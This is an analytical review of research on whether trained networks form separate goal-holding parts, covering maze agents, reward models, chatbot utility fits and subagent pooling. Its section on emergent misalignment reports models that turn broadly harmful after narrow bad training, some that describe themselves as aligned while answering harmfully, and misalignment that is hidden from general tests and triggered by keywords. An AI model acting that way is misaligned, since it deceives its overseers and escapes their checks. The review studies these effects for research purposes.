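Brown and Young trained 108 agents, enough to look for general patterns. Many of the agents learned to reach one object and then another. The mazes are grids of eight by eight squares, and an agent earns 1 for reaching the goal object and loses 0.1 for each step that doesn't reach it. Brown and Young first trained 12 agents, one for each combination of three colours and four shapes. They then retrained copies of each agent on every red or black object, which produced the other 96.

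The preference tests used 276 environments, one for every pair of 24 objects, and gave each agent 100 attempts at each pair. Some of the objects had a colour or shape that no agent had pursued in training.

They first checked whether the choices were coherent. If each object has a score, and the odds of choosing one object over another depend only on the difference between their scores, then the odds multiply. An agent that prefers a red cross to a blue ring by 3 to 1, and the blue ring to a black plus by 2 to 1, should prefer the red cross to the black plus by 6 to 1, or about 86% of the time. Training did not require this, since each agent had only ever faced one rewarded object at a time.

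Brown and Young fitted the scores to three quarters of an agent's pairs and used them to predict the rest. In 89.73% of the held-out pairs, the scores correctly predicted which object the agent chose more often. This figure excludes near-ties and is an average over a larger set of 298 agents, 190 of which trained with an unrewarded distractor object in some mazes.

A single score for each object is consistent with either a single blended objective or, as with apples and water, separate parts whose pushes add up. For example, if one part pushed towards red things with a strength of 1.05 and another towards crosses with a strength of 0.35, the red cross would have a score of 1.4.

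The result does count against some other arrangements, such as different parts taking control depending on which pair of objects is on the board. The agent might then prefer the cross to the ring, the ring to the plus and the plus to the cross, and no set of scores can fit those circular preferences. But the test would miss parts that take control depending on distance. Each preference is averaged over 100 mazes with objects in random places, so an agent whose choice depends partly on what is near, like the cheese-seeking one, could still end up with a steady score for every object.

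### How an early goal holds back a later one

The scores also show that an agent's first goal affects its preferences after training on a second. An agent trained on a blue diamond and then on a red cross still strongly preferred blue things and diamonds, as well as crosses. When an agent was trained on one red object and then on a red cross, its preference for red grew even stronger, but its preference for crosses was far weaker than that of an agent trained only on the red cross.

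Brown and Young explain both effects with a model that replaces the 4.8 million parameters of each agent with ten hidden, or latent, numbers. In its simplest form, each number is the score for one colour or shape, and an object's score v is the sum of the two that apply to it. When the object is alone in the maze, the modelled agent reaches it with probability

e^v / (1 + e^v).

Simulated training raises the goal's score to a target and then stops. The target that best fitted the real agents was about 1.43, which corresponds to reaching the goal 81% of the time. Each stage starts with the numbers the previous stage ended with.

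A small example shows why training on one goal reduces how much is learned about a later one. Suppose the target score is 1.4, all scores start at zero, and the scores for colours and shapes change equally fast. Each stage of training then splits the gap between the goal's score and the target equally between its colour and its shape. Training on a red diamond adds 0.7 to red and 0.7 to diamond. If the next goal is a red cross, its score is already 0.7 because it is red, so the gap is only 0.7, and red and cross gain 0.35 each.

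| Training | Red | Diamond | Cross |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red diamond only | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0 |
| Red cross only | 0.70 | 0 | 0.70 |
| Red diamond, then red cross | 1.05 | 0.70 | 0.35 |
| Red cross, then red diamond | 1.05 | 0.35 | 0.70 |
| Both, mixed throughout | 0.93 | 0.47 | 0.47 |

In the third row, the score for diamonds persists even though diamonds are no longer rewarded, the score for red has grown, and the score for crosses is only half what it is when the red cross is the only goal. Swapping the order of the goals swaps the scores of the two shapes. If the goals were a blue diamond and a red cross, which share no features, all four features would end at 0.7 in either order. Order also had no strong effect on the real agents when their goals shared no features.

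The last row applies the same rule to joint training, which Brown and Young did not study. If the goal switched between the two red objects from one episode to the next, neither shape would have an early advantage, and training would settle only when both objects had reached the target. Two AIs that agreed on equal terms would presumably want that result, and training on one AI's goal and then the other's would not produce it. The calculation covers only mazes with one goal at a time, not boards where both objects give reward and the agent has to learn which to give up.

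The full model also allows an agent to learn some features faster than others, and allows training on one feature to raise or lower the score of another. Shapes generally mattered more than colours. Crosses mattered most and black least, perhaps because the walls of the maze are black too. Under the fitted model, an agent whose scores start at zero and who is trained on a black cross would get 87% of its preference for that object from the shape and 13% from the colour. Similarly, in a merger, if the network recognises A's goal more easily than B's, equal weights in training may leave A with more influence over what the agent does in unfamiliar situations.

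Brown and Young measured the mismatch between their model's predictions and agents' actual choices, so lower scores are better. The model scored 0.151, compared with 0.368 for predicting every outcome with equal probability. A version that considered only the last stage of training scored 0.204, so earlier goals still affect agents' choices. But a version that ignored the order of the stages scored 0.153, almost as good as the full model. In a harder test, the researchers fitted the models to agents with one stage of training and predicted the choices of agents with two. The gap was larger in this test, with the full model scoring 0.185 and the version without order scoring 0.202.

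The small gap measures only how much worse a description of sequentially trained agents becomes when it ignores the order of the goals. It does not show that sequential training is nearly the same as joint training. Brown and Young also trained only one agent for each sequence of goals, and all the agents used the same kind of network.

The model's ten numbers summarise the agents' choices rather than their internal workings, and nobody has shown that the network contains a part for each number. The study passes the trade-off test in a loose sense and does not include the readout or removal tests.

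### Separate learners by design

Dulberg and colleagues trained a network on a merged objective and compared it with an agent made of separate learners. In their task, an agent has four needs. Each need starts at a level of 0.5, falls slightly at every step and should ideally stay at 5. Each corner of the grid is rich in one of the four resources, so the agent has to keep moving between corners. It has a single run of 30,000 steps to learn this.

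Each of the four learners received the same input as the single network, including the levels of all four needs, but was rewarded only for its own need. The agent moved in the direction with the highest total rating.

The researchers chose the discount factor that worked best for the single network and used it for both agents, which favored the single network. The agent with four learners still reached stable levels sooner, while the single network at first overshot its targets.

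The clearest difference was in exploration. A learning agent normally makes many random moves at the start and gradually fewer, and Dulberg and colleagues varied the length of this period from 1 step to 10,000. The single network did better the longer it explored. With an exploration period of only one step, the agent with four learners did at least as well as the best single networks. The researchers' explanation is that when the learner for one resource dominates the choice of moves, it exposes the others to parts of the grid they would not have chosen to visit.

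In the follow-up, *Having multiple selves helps learning agents explore and adapt*, the agents with separate learners also coped well as the number of conflicting needs grew. The paper attributes both this and their robustness to changes in the environment partly to exploration and partly to a more efficient representation of what each need requires.

One control is missing from the 2022 experiment. Besides distorting the test with one stuck need, the square root in the single network's reward sets different priorities in ordinary conditions. Write d₁ to d₄ for how far each need is from its target. The single network earned reward for reducing

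√(d₁⁴ + d₂⁴ + d₃⁴ + d₄⁴),

while the separate learners earned reward for reducing d₁², d₂² and so on. Suppose one need is two units off and another is one unit off. For the separate learners, a small improvement in the first is worth twice as much as the same improvement in the second. For the single network, it is worth eight times as much. The two agents were therefore pursuing somewhat different objectives. Training a single network on the plain sum of the four separate rewards would show how much of the advantage came from separation.

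Separation can also do harm. These learners use the standard method, in which each one rates a move as if it will also choose every later move. Suppose an apple lies one step to the left and water one step to the right, both are worth 1, the episode ends when the agent reaches either, and the discount is again 0.9 per step. The apple learner rates going left at 1 and waiting at 0.9, because its rating for waiting assumes the agent will go left next. The water learner rates going left at 0 and waiting at 0.9. Waiting gets 1.8 in total and going left gets 1, so the agent waits forever. A single network trained on the summed reward would rate waiting at 0.9 and going either way at 1, so it would move. The task with four needs may not reveal this problem, because it never ends and its discount was much steeper, at 0.5 per step.

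The researchers designed the separation in these agents, so the experiments are not evidence that a network would divide itself. Separate learners explore better, but gradient descent cannot select for that benefit, because it changes parameters according to the rewards that follow from the agent's moves and does not compare one way of organising the whole network with another. Evolution does select among whole animals, so the follow-up paper's suggestion that similar benefits explain "multiple selves" in people is plausible.

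### What it took for modules to form

In *Inducing, Detecting and Characterising Neural Modules*, Soligo, Ferraro and Boyle (2025) got separate modules to form within a single network by applying pressure during training. They used three small tasks. In the first, the agent had to go to the correct key out of two. In the second, it had to reach a goal while avoiding three moving obstacles, and the third was a three-dimensional version of the second. Each task gave a reward of 1 for success and 0 otherwise. The networks that chose the agent's moves had two hidden layers of 32 neurons each.

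To create the pressure, the researchers assigned every neuron a position on a plane and penalised connections according to their strength and length. The training program also occasionally swapped neurons within a layer if that would shorten important connections. The researchers then removed the weakest connections and trained the network a little longer without the penalty. As they raised the penalty, the networks separated into clusters with few connections between them. The clusters were less distinct if the penalty ignored length or if neurons were not swapped.

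By the time modules appeared, the agents' average returns had fallen by 11.4% in the task with obstacles, 12.5% in its three-dimensional version and 0.8% in the task with keys. The penalty had also removed around nine tenths or more of the networks' parameters, so much of what it removed was not essential.

The modules divided the agent's movements by direction. One handled left and right, another handled up and down, and in three dimensions another handled forward and backward. Soligo and colleagues confirmed this by setting all of a module's parameters to a large negative number, which in effect switched it off, and observing the agent for 10,000 episodes. In the three-dimensional task, switching off one module cut forward and backward moves by 83%. In the task with keys, switching off the up-and-down module cut those moves by 95%. The separation was less clean in a network with a weaker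 penalty, where switching off one module cut up-and-down moves by 91% but switching off the other cut left-and-right moves by only 42%.

Reversing the sign of a module's parameters did more damage than switching the module off. In the task with keys, up-and-down moves that ended an episode had originally led to 37 successes for every failure. Switching the module off reduced this to 9 successes for every failure. With the signs reversed, the agent consistently moved in the wrong direction, and there were 103 failures for every success.

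These modules pass a removal test for movement, with a much stronger result than anything in the cheese network, but they are not value-holding components. The obstacle tasks come closest to offering two aims, reaching the goal and avoiding obstacles, and no module specialized in either. Switching off a module in these tasks did not raise the share of moves that ended in failure, so the remaining module could apparently still avoid obstacles along its own direction. In the task with keys, both modules used the information about which key was correct, however strong the penalty was.

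The same method would probably divide the apples-and-water agent by direction too. The choice between left and right depends on the horizontal positions of the apples and water and hardly at all on their vertical positions, so a network needs fewer connections if it handles the two directions separately. Separating apples from water would save fewer connections, because every move depends on both. Switching off the up-and-down module would then stop the agent from reaching either apples or water on other rows. But if a badly designed test always put the apples above the agent and the water beside it, switching off each module in turn would seem to remove one value at a time.

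That prediction is untested, since each of the three tasks had only one reward. Soligo and colleagues also trained an agent to play the video game Pong, in which the paddle moves only up and down, and found a single module. The number of modules matched the number of axes along which the agent had to move.

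## Shared and separate machinery in jointly trained networks

Some small language models are closer to a merger than the agents in mazes and grid worlds, which had a single reward, learned their goals one after another, or had separate learners by design. Researchers trained these language models on two objectives at once and then examined their internals. In *Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models*, Tanwar and Atanasova (2026) trained 54 models on helpfulness, on harmlessness or on both, and searched for the neurons behind each objective.

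### One score for two objectives

A reward model is a language model that ends in a single number, a score for an answer to a prompt. Developers train it on pairs of answers that people have compared, then use its scores as the reward for training a chatbot. If r₁ is the score of the answer people preferred and r₂ is the score of the other one, training reduces

−log σ(r₁ − r₂),

where σ converts a number into a probability. Equal scores give a loss of 0.69, and a lead of two points for the preferred answer gives 0.13.

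Tanwar and Atanasova used about 161,000 comparisons, some about helpfulness and the rest about harmlessness. They trained three versions of each of six pretrained language models, the largest with 1.7 billion parameters: one on helpfulness, one on harmlessness and one on both. They trained each version with three random seeds. Each comparison is about only one of the two objectives, so the combined training is like a grid world where some episodes have only apples and others only water.

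The table shows average accuracy on four of their tests. In each, the model has to score the better of two answers higher, so guessing would be right 50% of the time.

| Test | Harmless-only | Helpful-only | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse a request that calls for refusal | 98.7% | 11.5% | 86.1% |
| Answer a harmless request that sounds dangerous | 5.8% | 91.4% | 63.9% |
| Choose the better of two ordinary answers | 17.8% | 87.4% | 88.4% |
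| Choose a good answer over one that only looks helpful | 74.3% | 23.5% | 21.4% |

The helpful-only and harmless-only models are nearly opposites. Their accuracies add up to between 97% and 110% in every row, and exact opposites would add up to 100%. This could happen if both models relied on the same feature, such as how eagerly an answer complies, but gave it opposite signs. Tanwar and Atanasova instead read the last row as a sign that harmlessness training makes a model harder to fool. But the harmless-only model did far worse than guessing on ordinary answers, and a general bias against eager answers would explain both results.

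Averaged over the first two rows, the combined model is right 75% of the time. The other two models score about 52% and 51%, so they hardly distinguish dangerous requests from harmless ones. Whatever makes that distinction in the combined model belongs to neither objective alone, as with the apples-and-water agent's rule for when to give up an apple.

Tanwar and Atanasova emphasise the drawbacks of combined training. Of the cases that at least one of the other two models got right, the combined model got only 62% right on harmlessness tests and 57% on helpfulness tests. This measure is harsh when the other two models are near opposites, because one of them is then right in almost every case and the measure is little higher than the combined model's accuracy.

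A fairer measure is each model's accuracy on held-out comparisons of the kind it was trained on. In one family of models, the version with 135 million parameters reached 64.4% with combined training and about 70% with either objective alone. The version with 1.7 billion parameters reached 73.2% with combined training, compared with 74.5% for helpfulness alone and 73.8% for harmlessness alone. The gap shrank from about six points to about one as the models grew. The other family, GPT-2, showed no such trend.

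### The neurons behind the scores

To find the neurons for each objective, Tanwar and Atanasova averaged every neuron's activity over the relevant texts and kept the most active tenth. They made one list from the helpful-only model and another from the harmless-only model. About 50% of the neurons on at least one list were on both. Random lists with the same number of neurons in each layer as the real lists overlapped by 30%. That is higher than the overlap of about 5% expected for random tenths of the whole network, because both real lists cluster in the late layers.

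The method does not subtract a neuron's activity on other kinds of text. Both versions started from the same pretrained network, so a neuron that is active on almost any English text could appear on both lists without serving either objective in particular. The overlap alone is therefore weak evidence that the objectives share machinery.

Tanwar and Atanasova then switched off three groups of neurons in the combined model and measured the change in accuracy, in percentage points:

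| Neurons switched off | Harmlessness tests | Helpfulness tests |
|---|---|---|
| On both lists | −10.0 | −4.4 |
| On the harmlessness list only | −1.2 | −0.8 |
| On the helpfulness list only | 0.0 | −0.8 |

They conclude that the shared neurons largely determine how the combined model behaves. The shared group has a larger effect partly because it contains more neurons. With an overlap of 50%, it is about twice as large as either of the other groups, but its effect on harmlessness tests is more than eight times as large.

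The averages hide a difference between the effects of removing the shared neurons and removing the harmlessness-only neurons. Without the shared neurons, accuracy fell by 25.5 points on one set of requests that call for refusal and by 5.8 points on the matching set of harmless requests. Both results moved towards chance, as they would after general damage to the scoring. Without the harmlessness-only neurons, accuracy fell by 3.8 to 5.9 points on five tests that call for refusal and rose by 6.2 and 9.7 points on two that call for an answer. The model had come to favour answering more in general, and the gains and losses nearly cancelled out in the average. Removing the helpfulness-only neurons changed these results by less than two points, mostly in the opposite direction.

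The combined model may therefore contain a small component that makes refusal more likely, alongside a larger amount of shared machinery. Testing the same number of randomly chosen neurons on these tests would show whether such a small shift is more than chance.

Another of the study's results is weaker evidence of rivalry than it appears. Switching off the harmlessness neurons in the harmless-only model lowered its accuracy on harmlessness tests by 12 points on average and slightly raised its accuracy on helpfulness tests. Tanwar and Atanasova infer that these neurons hold back the opposing objective. But accuracy fell from 98.7% to about 71% on requests that call for refusal, and rose from 5.8% to about 33% on harmless requests that sound dangerous. Both figures moved more than halfway to 50%, as could happen if the model's scores became more random. That would raise accuracy on a test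 the model almost always got wrong, whether or not the neurons had been holding anything back.

### Opposite pushes through the same neurons

Tanwar and Atanasova also used activation patching, copying the activity of the shared neurons into the combined model, first from the helpful-only model and then from the harmless-only model. They scored each test +1 if both copies changed accuracy in the same direction, −1 if they changed it in opposite directions and 0 if neither had an effect. On harmlessness tests the average was −0.50, equivalent to three opposite results for every matching one, compared with +0.375 for random neurons. On helpfulness tests the average was −0.04, compared with +0.09 for random neurons, so there was hardly any effect.

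The researchers conclude that the two objectives compete within the same neurons. However, the opposing activity in this experiment came from two other networks. Suppose a neuron tracks how far an answer complies with a request, and its activity is high in the helpful-only model and low in the harmless-only one. Copying the high value into the combined model would push it one way, and copying the low value would push it the other. When the combined model runs normally, that neuron has only one value, which could be a blended judgement. The patching result fits a single objective at least as well as it fits two parts in conflict.

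The study may also have missed the machinery that separates dangerous requests from harmless ones, because it chose neurons from the single-objective models and that machinery exists mainly in the combined model. A reward model scores text and takes no actions, so it cannot pursue an outcome by a new route or change the balance between its objectives. These experiments can therefore address the readout and removal tests, but not pursuit or rivalry.

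### Separation across many neurons

Saha and colleagues ablated directions in a network's activity and could separate tasks that shared neurons, so the overlap between the lists does not rule out separate parts. If one neuron's activity is helpfulness plus harmlessness and another's is helpfulness minus harmlessness, both neurons would appear on both lists, but a researcher could still delete either quantity and keep the other.

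Saha and colleagues also looked for hidden divisions in networks that process images and text. Their image test used scenes redrawn in many artistic styles, so that each picture had 99 others showing the same scene and 99 in the same style. They trained a transformation to split a network's activity into a part for content and a part for style, then found each picture's 99 nearest neighbours in each part.

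In one large vision network, sorting whole neurons into a style group and a content group barely separated style from content. The style group found only 1.1 times as many pictures in the same style as the content group did, and the content group found only 1.02 times as many pictures of the same scene as the style group did. Dividing the network along rotated axes instead raised these ratios to 7.2 and 2.6. Dropping the requirement that the axes be at right angles raised them to 16.1 and 5.3.

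Language models showed a similar division between grammar and meaning. The researchers scored each part's advantage over the other on a scale where 1 means the other part finds no matches. The grammar part's advantage at finding sentences with the same structure rose from 0.33 with whole neurons to 0.94 with the most flexible axes. The meaning part's advantage at finding paraphrases rose from 0.16 to 0.66.

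These results come from nearest-neighbour lookups, so they show that the two kinds of information can be read separately. Whether deleting one would leave the other working remains open. The separated information is also about the input, such as what a picture shows or how it looks, rather than the training objectives. The method could still be applied to a combined reward model. If deleting a helpfulness direction left the model's caution intact, and deleting a caution direction left its helpfulness intact, the two objectives would pass the removal test despite sharing neurons.

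### Parallel copies of one concept

Networks sometimes keep two copies of something they could share. In *Language models struggle with compartmentalization*, Howe and Wingate (2026) gave language models the same kind of English text in up to eight encodings. A language model reads text as numbered tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The vocabulary had 16,384 tokens, and each new encoding added 16,384 to every token's number. A word that was token 500 in the first encoding became token 16,884 in the second, and nothing in the numbers linked the two. A model could learn English once and apply it to every encoding, or learn it again for each.

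The models largely learned it again. A 42-million-parameter model needed five times as many training steps to reach a given prediction error with eight disguises as with one. The extra error remained even after a million steps, and it grew with the number of disguises in models with about one million to one billion parameters.

When Howe and Wingate gave each word the same starting values in every disguise, the model learned as efficiently as it did with only one disguise. A shared solution therefore existed, and gradient descent could keep it but did not find one from an ordinary random start.

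Training models on passages that appeared first in one disguise and then in another often failed to reduce the duplication. Models soon learned to translate almost perfectly, yet most still processed each disguise separately. The translations did reduce the duplication when there were eight disguises, but in the model with a billion parameters they had to make up about half of the training data. Weight decay, a standard method that keeps parameters small, allowed the same improvement with six disguises.

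Training did not remove the duplication, even though it raised the models' error throughout a very long run. This counts against any general claim that training removes waste. But both copies held knowledge of English and were used to predict the next token, so they did not serve different objectives.

Sharing machinery can also make a model worse at one of its tasks. Howe and Wingate invented 15,000 people and wrote the same facts about them both as biographies and as question-answer pairs. A model trained only on the biographies recalled 83.8% of the facts when continuing a biography. A model trained on both formats recalled only 18.8%, although it answered nearly all the questions correctly. When the two formats used separate token IDs, recall from biographies rose to 51.5%. The easier question format had taken capacity from the biographies, and separating the tokens reduced this effect.

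Either problem could arise with two founders. If A's episodes and B's episodes describe the world in different formats, the merged network might learn two copies of the same navigation skill. Switching off one copy would then stop the network from pursuing apples but leave it pursuing water, even though the copies differ only in which format they can read. If the formats match, the network may learn the harder objective less well. These are only possibilities, because the disguises are an extreme case and most of the results come from single training runs on small models.

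### Tasks, cues and starting conditions

Some kinds of training force a network to represent different quantities separately. Vafidis, Bhargava and Rangel (2024), in *Disentangling Representations Through Multi-Task Learning*, proved a theorem about networks that answer several yes-or-no questions from noisy evidence. Suppose the evidence concerns two hidden quantities, the amounts of food a and water w at some place, and each question asks whether a weighted sum of them exceeds a threshold. If the network gives the correct probability for every answer, and there are at least as many independent questions as quantities, its internal state must contain an estimate of each quantity.

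The proof works because, when evidence is noisy, the probability in each answer depends on how far the sum is from the threshold. A probability near 50% means that the sum is close to the threshold, and a probability near 100% means that it is far above. Each answer can therefore be used to calculate one sum. If two answers give 0.6a + 0.4w = 0.28 and 0.4a + 0.6w = 0.32, then a must be 0.2 and w must be 0.4. Without noise, every probability would be 0 or 1, and the distance could not be calculated.

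The guarantee does not apply to an agent that only ever judges 0.6a + 0.4w, because a single sum does not determine a and w. It does apply if the weights vary, for example because the agent is sometimes hungry and sometimes thirsty. Vafidis and colleagues trained small networks on tasks of this kind and found the predicted separation, with the directions representing the two quantities closer to right angles as the number of tasks grew. Separating the information in this way makes the readout test easy to pass, but it does not show whether any part of the network drives the agent toward food as such.

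Cues about which task applies can divide a network's machinery, but the division may be hard to see. *The computational role of structure in neural activity and connectivity* shows this in networks that receive two stimuli and a cue about which one to report. If the connections to the output start out strong, training changes the rest of the network little, a regime researchers call "lazy". Each neuron still responds to a random mixture of the stimuli, so the neurons' activity reveals no groups.

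The groups differ in their connections. Among the neurons active under the first cue, those excited by the first stimulus have output connections that carry it forward, while the second stimulus's contributions cancel out. The reverse holds under the second cue, so the network is separating a rule about which input to report. If the output connections start out weak, training adjusts all the weights, and the groups also appear in the neurons' activity. Researchers who choose neurons by their activity, as Tanwar and Atanasova did, could therefore overlook a division that exists only in the connections.

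A network has less need to divide when its objectives draw on the same knowledge. In *Predictive and feedback signals differently shape the formation of language representations*, Yang, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained tiny language models on an artificial language. One model learned to predict the next word, another to judge whether sentences were grammatical, and a third to do both. The third model produced new grammatical sentences 96% of the time, compared with 91% for the prediction model. It judged sentences with 97% accuracy, compared with 100% for the judging model.

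Yang and colleagues compared the models by measuring which sentences produced similar internal activity in each one. In the last layer, the similarity patterns of the two single-objective models correlated at only 0.08. The joint model's pattern correlated at 0.54 with the judging model's and 0.27 with the prediction model's. The joint model did both tasks well, but its internal activity was more like the judging model's. A similar imbalance could occur even when two objectives are given equal weight.

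### Whether a chatbot's choices fit one utility function

Developers train large chatbots on many objectives at once, so the chatbots' choices offer a test of what such training does to preferences. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, gave 23 language models pairs drawn from 500 outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the right to own property, and asked which they preferred. They then fitted a utility to each outcome. In their model, the utility of an outcome x varies from one choice to the next around an average μ(x) with a spread σ(x), and the probability of choosing x over y is

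Φ( (μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ(x)² + σ(y)²) ),

where Φ is the cumulative bell curve. If the averages differ by 1 and both spreads are 1, the model should choose x about 76% of the time.

The fit improved with model size. Random choices among three outcomes would produce circular preferences in 25% of cases, but the largest models produced them in fewer than 1%. In large models, probes of internal activity predicted the utilities almost as accurately as the direct fit did. When Mazeika and colleagues asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a museum fire, the largest models named their highest-utility option more than 60% of the time.

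*When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) found a similar fit in seven newer models. Utilities fitted to their choices on four subjects, including animals and public policy, predicted an average of 94.4% of held-out choices. The paper also reports a gap between these utilities and the models' behaviour, so a model that ranks options consistently on a questionnaire may not act on that ranking.

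A good fit is evidence against parts that take turns or veto each other, but not against separate parts whose ratings are added together. The same is true of the scores that Brown and Young fitted to their agents' choices.

How researchers ask the questions can also make choices look more orderly. Mazeika and colleagues presented each pair in both orders and pooled the answers, so a model that always picks the first option would look indifferent between the two. *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026) tested 30 models on choices between earlier and later rewards. For delays of one to five years, several families of models gave the same answer less than half the time when the options swapped places.

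Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) replied directly to Mazeika and colleagues in *LLMs Contain Multitudes* by varying the task a model was doing when it chose between outcomes. They asked five models to compare 50 outcomes with no stated task, and again while writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script. The broad rankings changed little, with an average correlation of 0.96 between contexts. Saving a life still ranked above receiving money, which ranked above debt. But 60.8% of the outcomes changed rank significantly between at least one pair of contexts.

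Exchange rates between outcomes changed more. A fixed utility function should keep the ratio between the values of two outcomes constant, but for the typical pair, the largest ratio across the five contexts was 2.47 times the smallest. Sampling error would produce some difference by itself, since this compares the highest of five estimates with the lowest. It less easily explains the most striking case, in which Claude Sonnet 4.6, while writing a school essay, ranked preventing an AI from modifying itself above preventing one death in six of seven world regions. It did so for two regions while writing a video script and for none in the other three contexts.

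In another part of the study, the models compared countries on qualities such as culture and democracy. Changing the context significantly altered one model's choices in 37% of comparisons, compared with 10% for paraphrasing the question and 5% for changing the randomness of the model's output.

Shard theory predicts this pattern, in which the strength of a model's values depends on the situation. But a model with one steady aim, to write what suits the assignment, would behave the same way if it judged that Reddit posts and school essays call for different opinions. Trhlik and colleagues leave open whether the context changes a model's preferences or its guess about what the user expects. To distinguish the two, a test would need choices with consequences that the model has reason to care about in every context, such as points that count towards the same task.

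*LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* (Ford, Bahk et al., 2026) reports that no single utility function could reproduce six models' estimates of what flights, apartments and hotels were worth. This doesn't show that the models have separate internal factions. They were estimating another person's preferences from a description, and a model whose own values are perfectly consistent could still estimate someone else's poorly.

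### How far narrow training spreads

As *Knowingly Wrong* (2026) recounts, Betley and colleagues found in 2025 that training a language model on a narrow set of bad examples can make it misaligned in general, an effect they called emergent misalignment. They trained models on computer code with security flaws, and the models then gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to code. This is the opposite of what should happen if a network kept its goals in sealed compartments, because training on one narrow task would then change only one compartment.

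The spread depends on what the examples imply about their author. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) notes that most of the broad effect disappeared when the same flawed code was explained as being for a security course. The paper traces the effect to a small set of directions in a model's activity that exist before the narrow training begins. It finds that four unrelated kinds of bad data share these directions, and it connects the directions with personas, the characters a model can write as.

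Deleting these directions from the model's activity throughout training cut the rate of broadly misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero. Adding them to a model that had received no bad training raised the rate to as much as 45.4%. Removing them from the parameter updates instead lowered the rate only to 26.6%. Keeping A's updates out of certain directions might therefore fail to protect B's goals, because the rest of the network can still learn to activate those directions.

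Individual features can also have a large effect. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) compared four models before and after training that made them misaligned. Strengthening a single feature in an aligned model made as many as 62% of its answers misaligned, and adjusting features in misaligned models returned them nearly to normal. The researchers then searched a million web documents for text that activated these features and found stories about villains and domination.

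Such a feature is closer to a value-holding component than anything in the reward models, because it pushes answers in one direction across unrelated subjects and researchers can add or remove it. But it formed while the model was learning to predict text, before the training that brought it out, and it does not correspond to either of two objectives that developers combined. A merged network built on a pretrained language model might likewise have divisions that its founders did not choose, such as between kinds of character, and A and B might both use the same kinds.

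Researchers still dispute why the effect spreads. *Knowingly Wrong* cites work by Soligo and others suggesting that gradient descent finds a general change of character more easily than a change confined to one subject. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) argues that a shift towards darker characters only partly explains the effect, and that the model's ability to represent distinct characters also breaks down. If so, some of the spread would result from damage to the model and would be weaker evidence of shared values.

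Training on bad data can make a model's answers harmful without changing how it describes itself. In *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona*, Weckauff, Zhang and Andriushchenko (2026) trained one model on six kinds of bad data, including flawed code and risky financial advice. Some of the resulting models gave harmful answers and described themselves as misaligned, while others gave harmful answers but identified as aligned AI systems. Founders therefore could not rely on asking a merged AI which goals it has.

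Training can also confine the effect to certain situations. According to *Knowingly Wrong*, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) produced models that were misaligned only when particular keywords or contexts appeared. Mixing the bad data with good data, or following it with harmless training, hid the misalignment from general tests but left it intact on prompts resembling the original bad examples. If goals behave the same way, an AI trained for A and later retrained on the merged objective could pass every ordinary test of the agreed weights but still pursue A alone on boards like those in its original training.

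## A mathematical model of subagents inside a network

The experiments so far look for parts in a trained network, but Su Hyeong Lee, Risi Kondor and Richard Ngo start by assuming that a network's choices come from several subagents. Their paper, *Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks*, released in 2025 and published at a machine-learning conference in 2026, shows when every subagent does better within the whole than it would alone.

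### Two ways to average

In this theory, a subagent is a probability distribution over outcomes. The idea comes from active inference, a theory in which an agent acts to bring about what it predicts, so a high probability for an outcome also represents a preference for it.

Suppose the apples-and-water agent can end an episode at an apple, at water or at an oasis that has both. One part leans towards apples and the other towards water, but both strongly favour the oasis. The table shows the probabilities each part assigns to the three outcomes and two ways of combining them with equal weights.

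| | Apple | Water | Oasis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apple part, P₁ | 0.07 | 0.03 | 0.90 |
| Water part, P₂ | 0.03 | 0.07 | 0.90 |
| Logarithmic pool | 0.046 | 0.046 | 0.908 |
| Plain average | 0.050 | 0.050 | 0.900 |

Lee, Kondor and Ngo use the logarithmic pool, which is a weighted geometric average:

P(o) = P₁(o)^β₁ × P₂(o)^β₂ / Z.

Here o is an outcome, P₁(o) and P₂(o) are the probabilities that the two parts give it, and P(o) is its probability for the whole agent. The weights β₁ and β₂ add up to 1, and Z is the number that makes the agent's probabilities add up to 1. For the apple, the top of the fraction is √(0.07 × 0.03), or about 0.0458. It is the same for water, and 0.9 for the oasis. The three values add up to 0.992, and dividing each by that sum gives the third row.

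Taking a plain average is equivalent to tossing a coin to decide which part's probabilities to use, so no part can block an outcome that another part makes likely. A logarithmic pool uses a rescaled geometric average, which lets a part veto an outcome by giving it a probability of zero, or nearly veto it with a very low one. If one part gives an outcome 0.5 and the other gives it 0.0001, the plain average is 0.25, while the geometric average is 0.007 before rescaling.

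The logarithm of the pool is a weighted sum of log P₁ and log P₂, minus a constant. This is the sum in Harsanyi's theorem, with log probabilities as the members' utilities.

### The welfare gap

Lee, Kondor and Ngo define a part's welfare as the expected logarithm of its own probabilities. Its welfare gap compares two cases:

Δᵢ = Σ P(o) log Pᵢ(o) − Σ Pᵢ(o) log Pᵢ(o).

Both sums run over all outcomes. The first is part i's expected log score when the whole agent determines the outcome, and the second is its expected log score when the part alone determines it. A positive gap means the part gains by joining.

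Alone, the apple part scores

0.07 × (−2.66) + 0.03 × (−3.51) + 0.90 × (−0.105) = −0.386.

In the pool it scores −0.381, a gain of about 0.006. The water part gains the same amount. Under the plain average, both would fall to −0.403.

The net gain comes from two shifts in probability. Compared with the apple part's own choices, the pool gives the apple 0.024 less probability. It moves 0.016 of that to water, and the apple part loses about 0.014 as a result. It moves the other 0.008 to the oasis, and the apple part gains about 0.019. The second shift is smaller but has the larger effect because the apple part rates the oasis far above the apple.

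For a second pair, (0.4, 0.1, 0.5) and (0.1, 0.4, 0.5), the pool is about (0.222, 0.222, 0.556), and each part's score falls from −0.943 to −1.100. The oasis is still both parts' favourite and still becomes more likely. But each part rates it only slightly above its second choice, so this adds about 0.012 to the part's score, while the shift towards its least favoured outcome subtracts 0.169.

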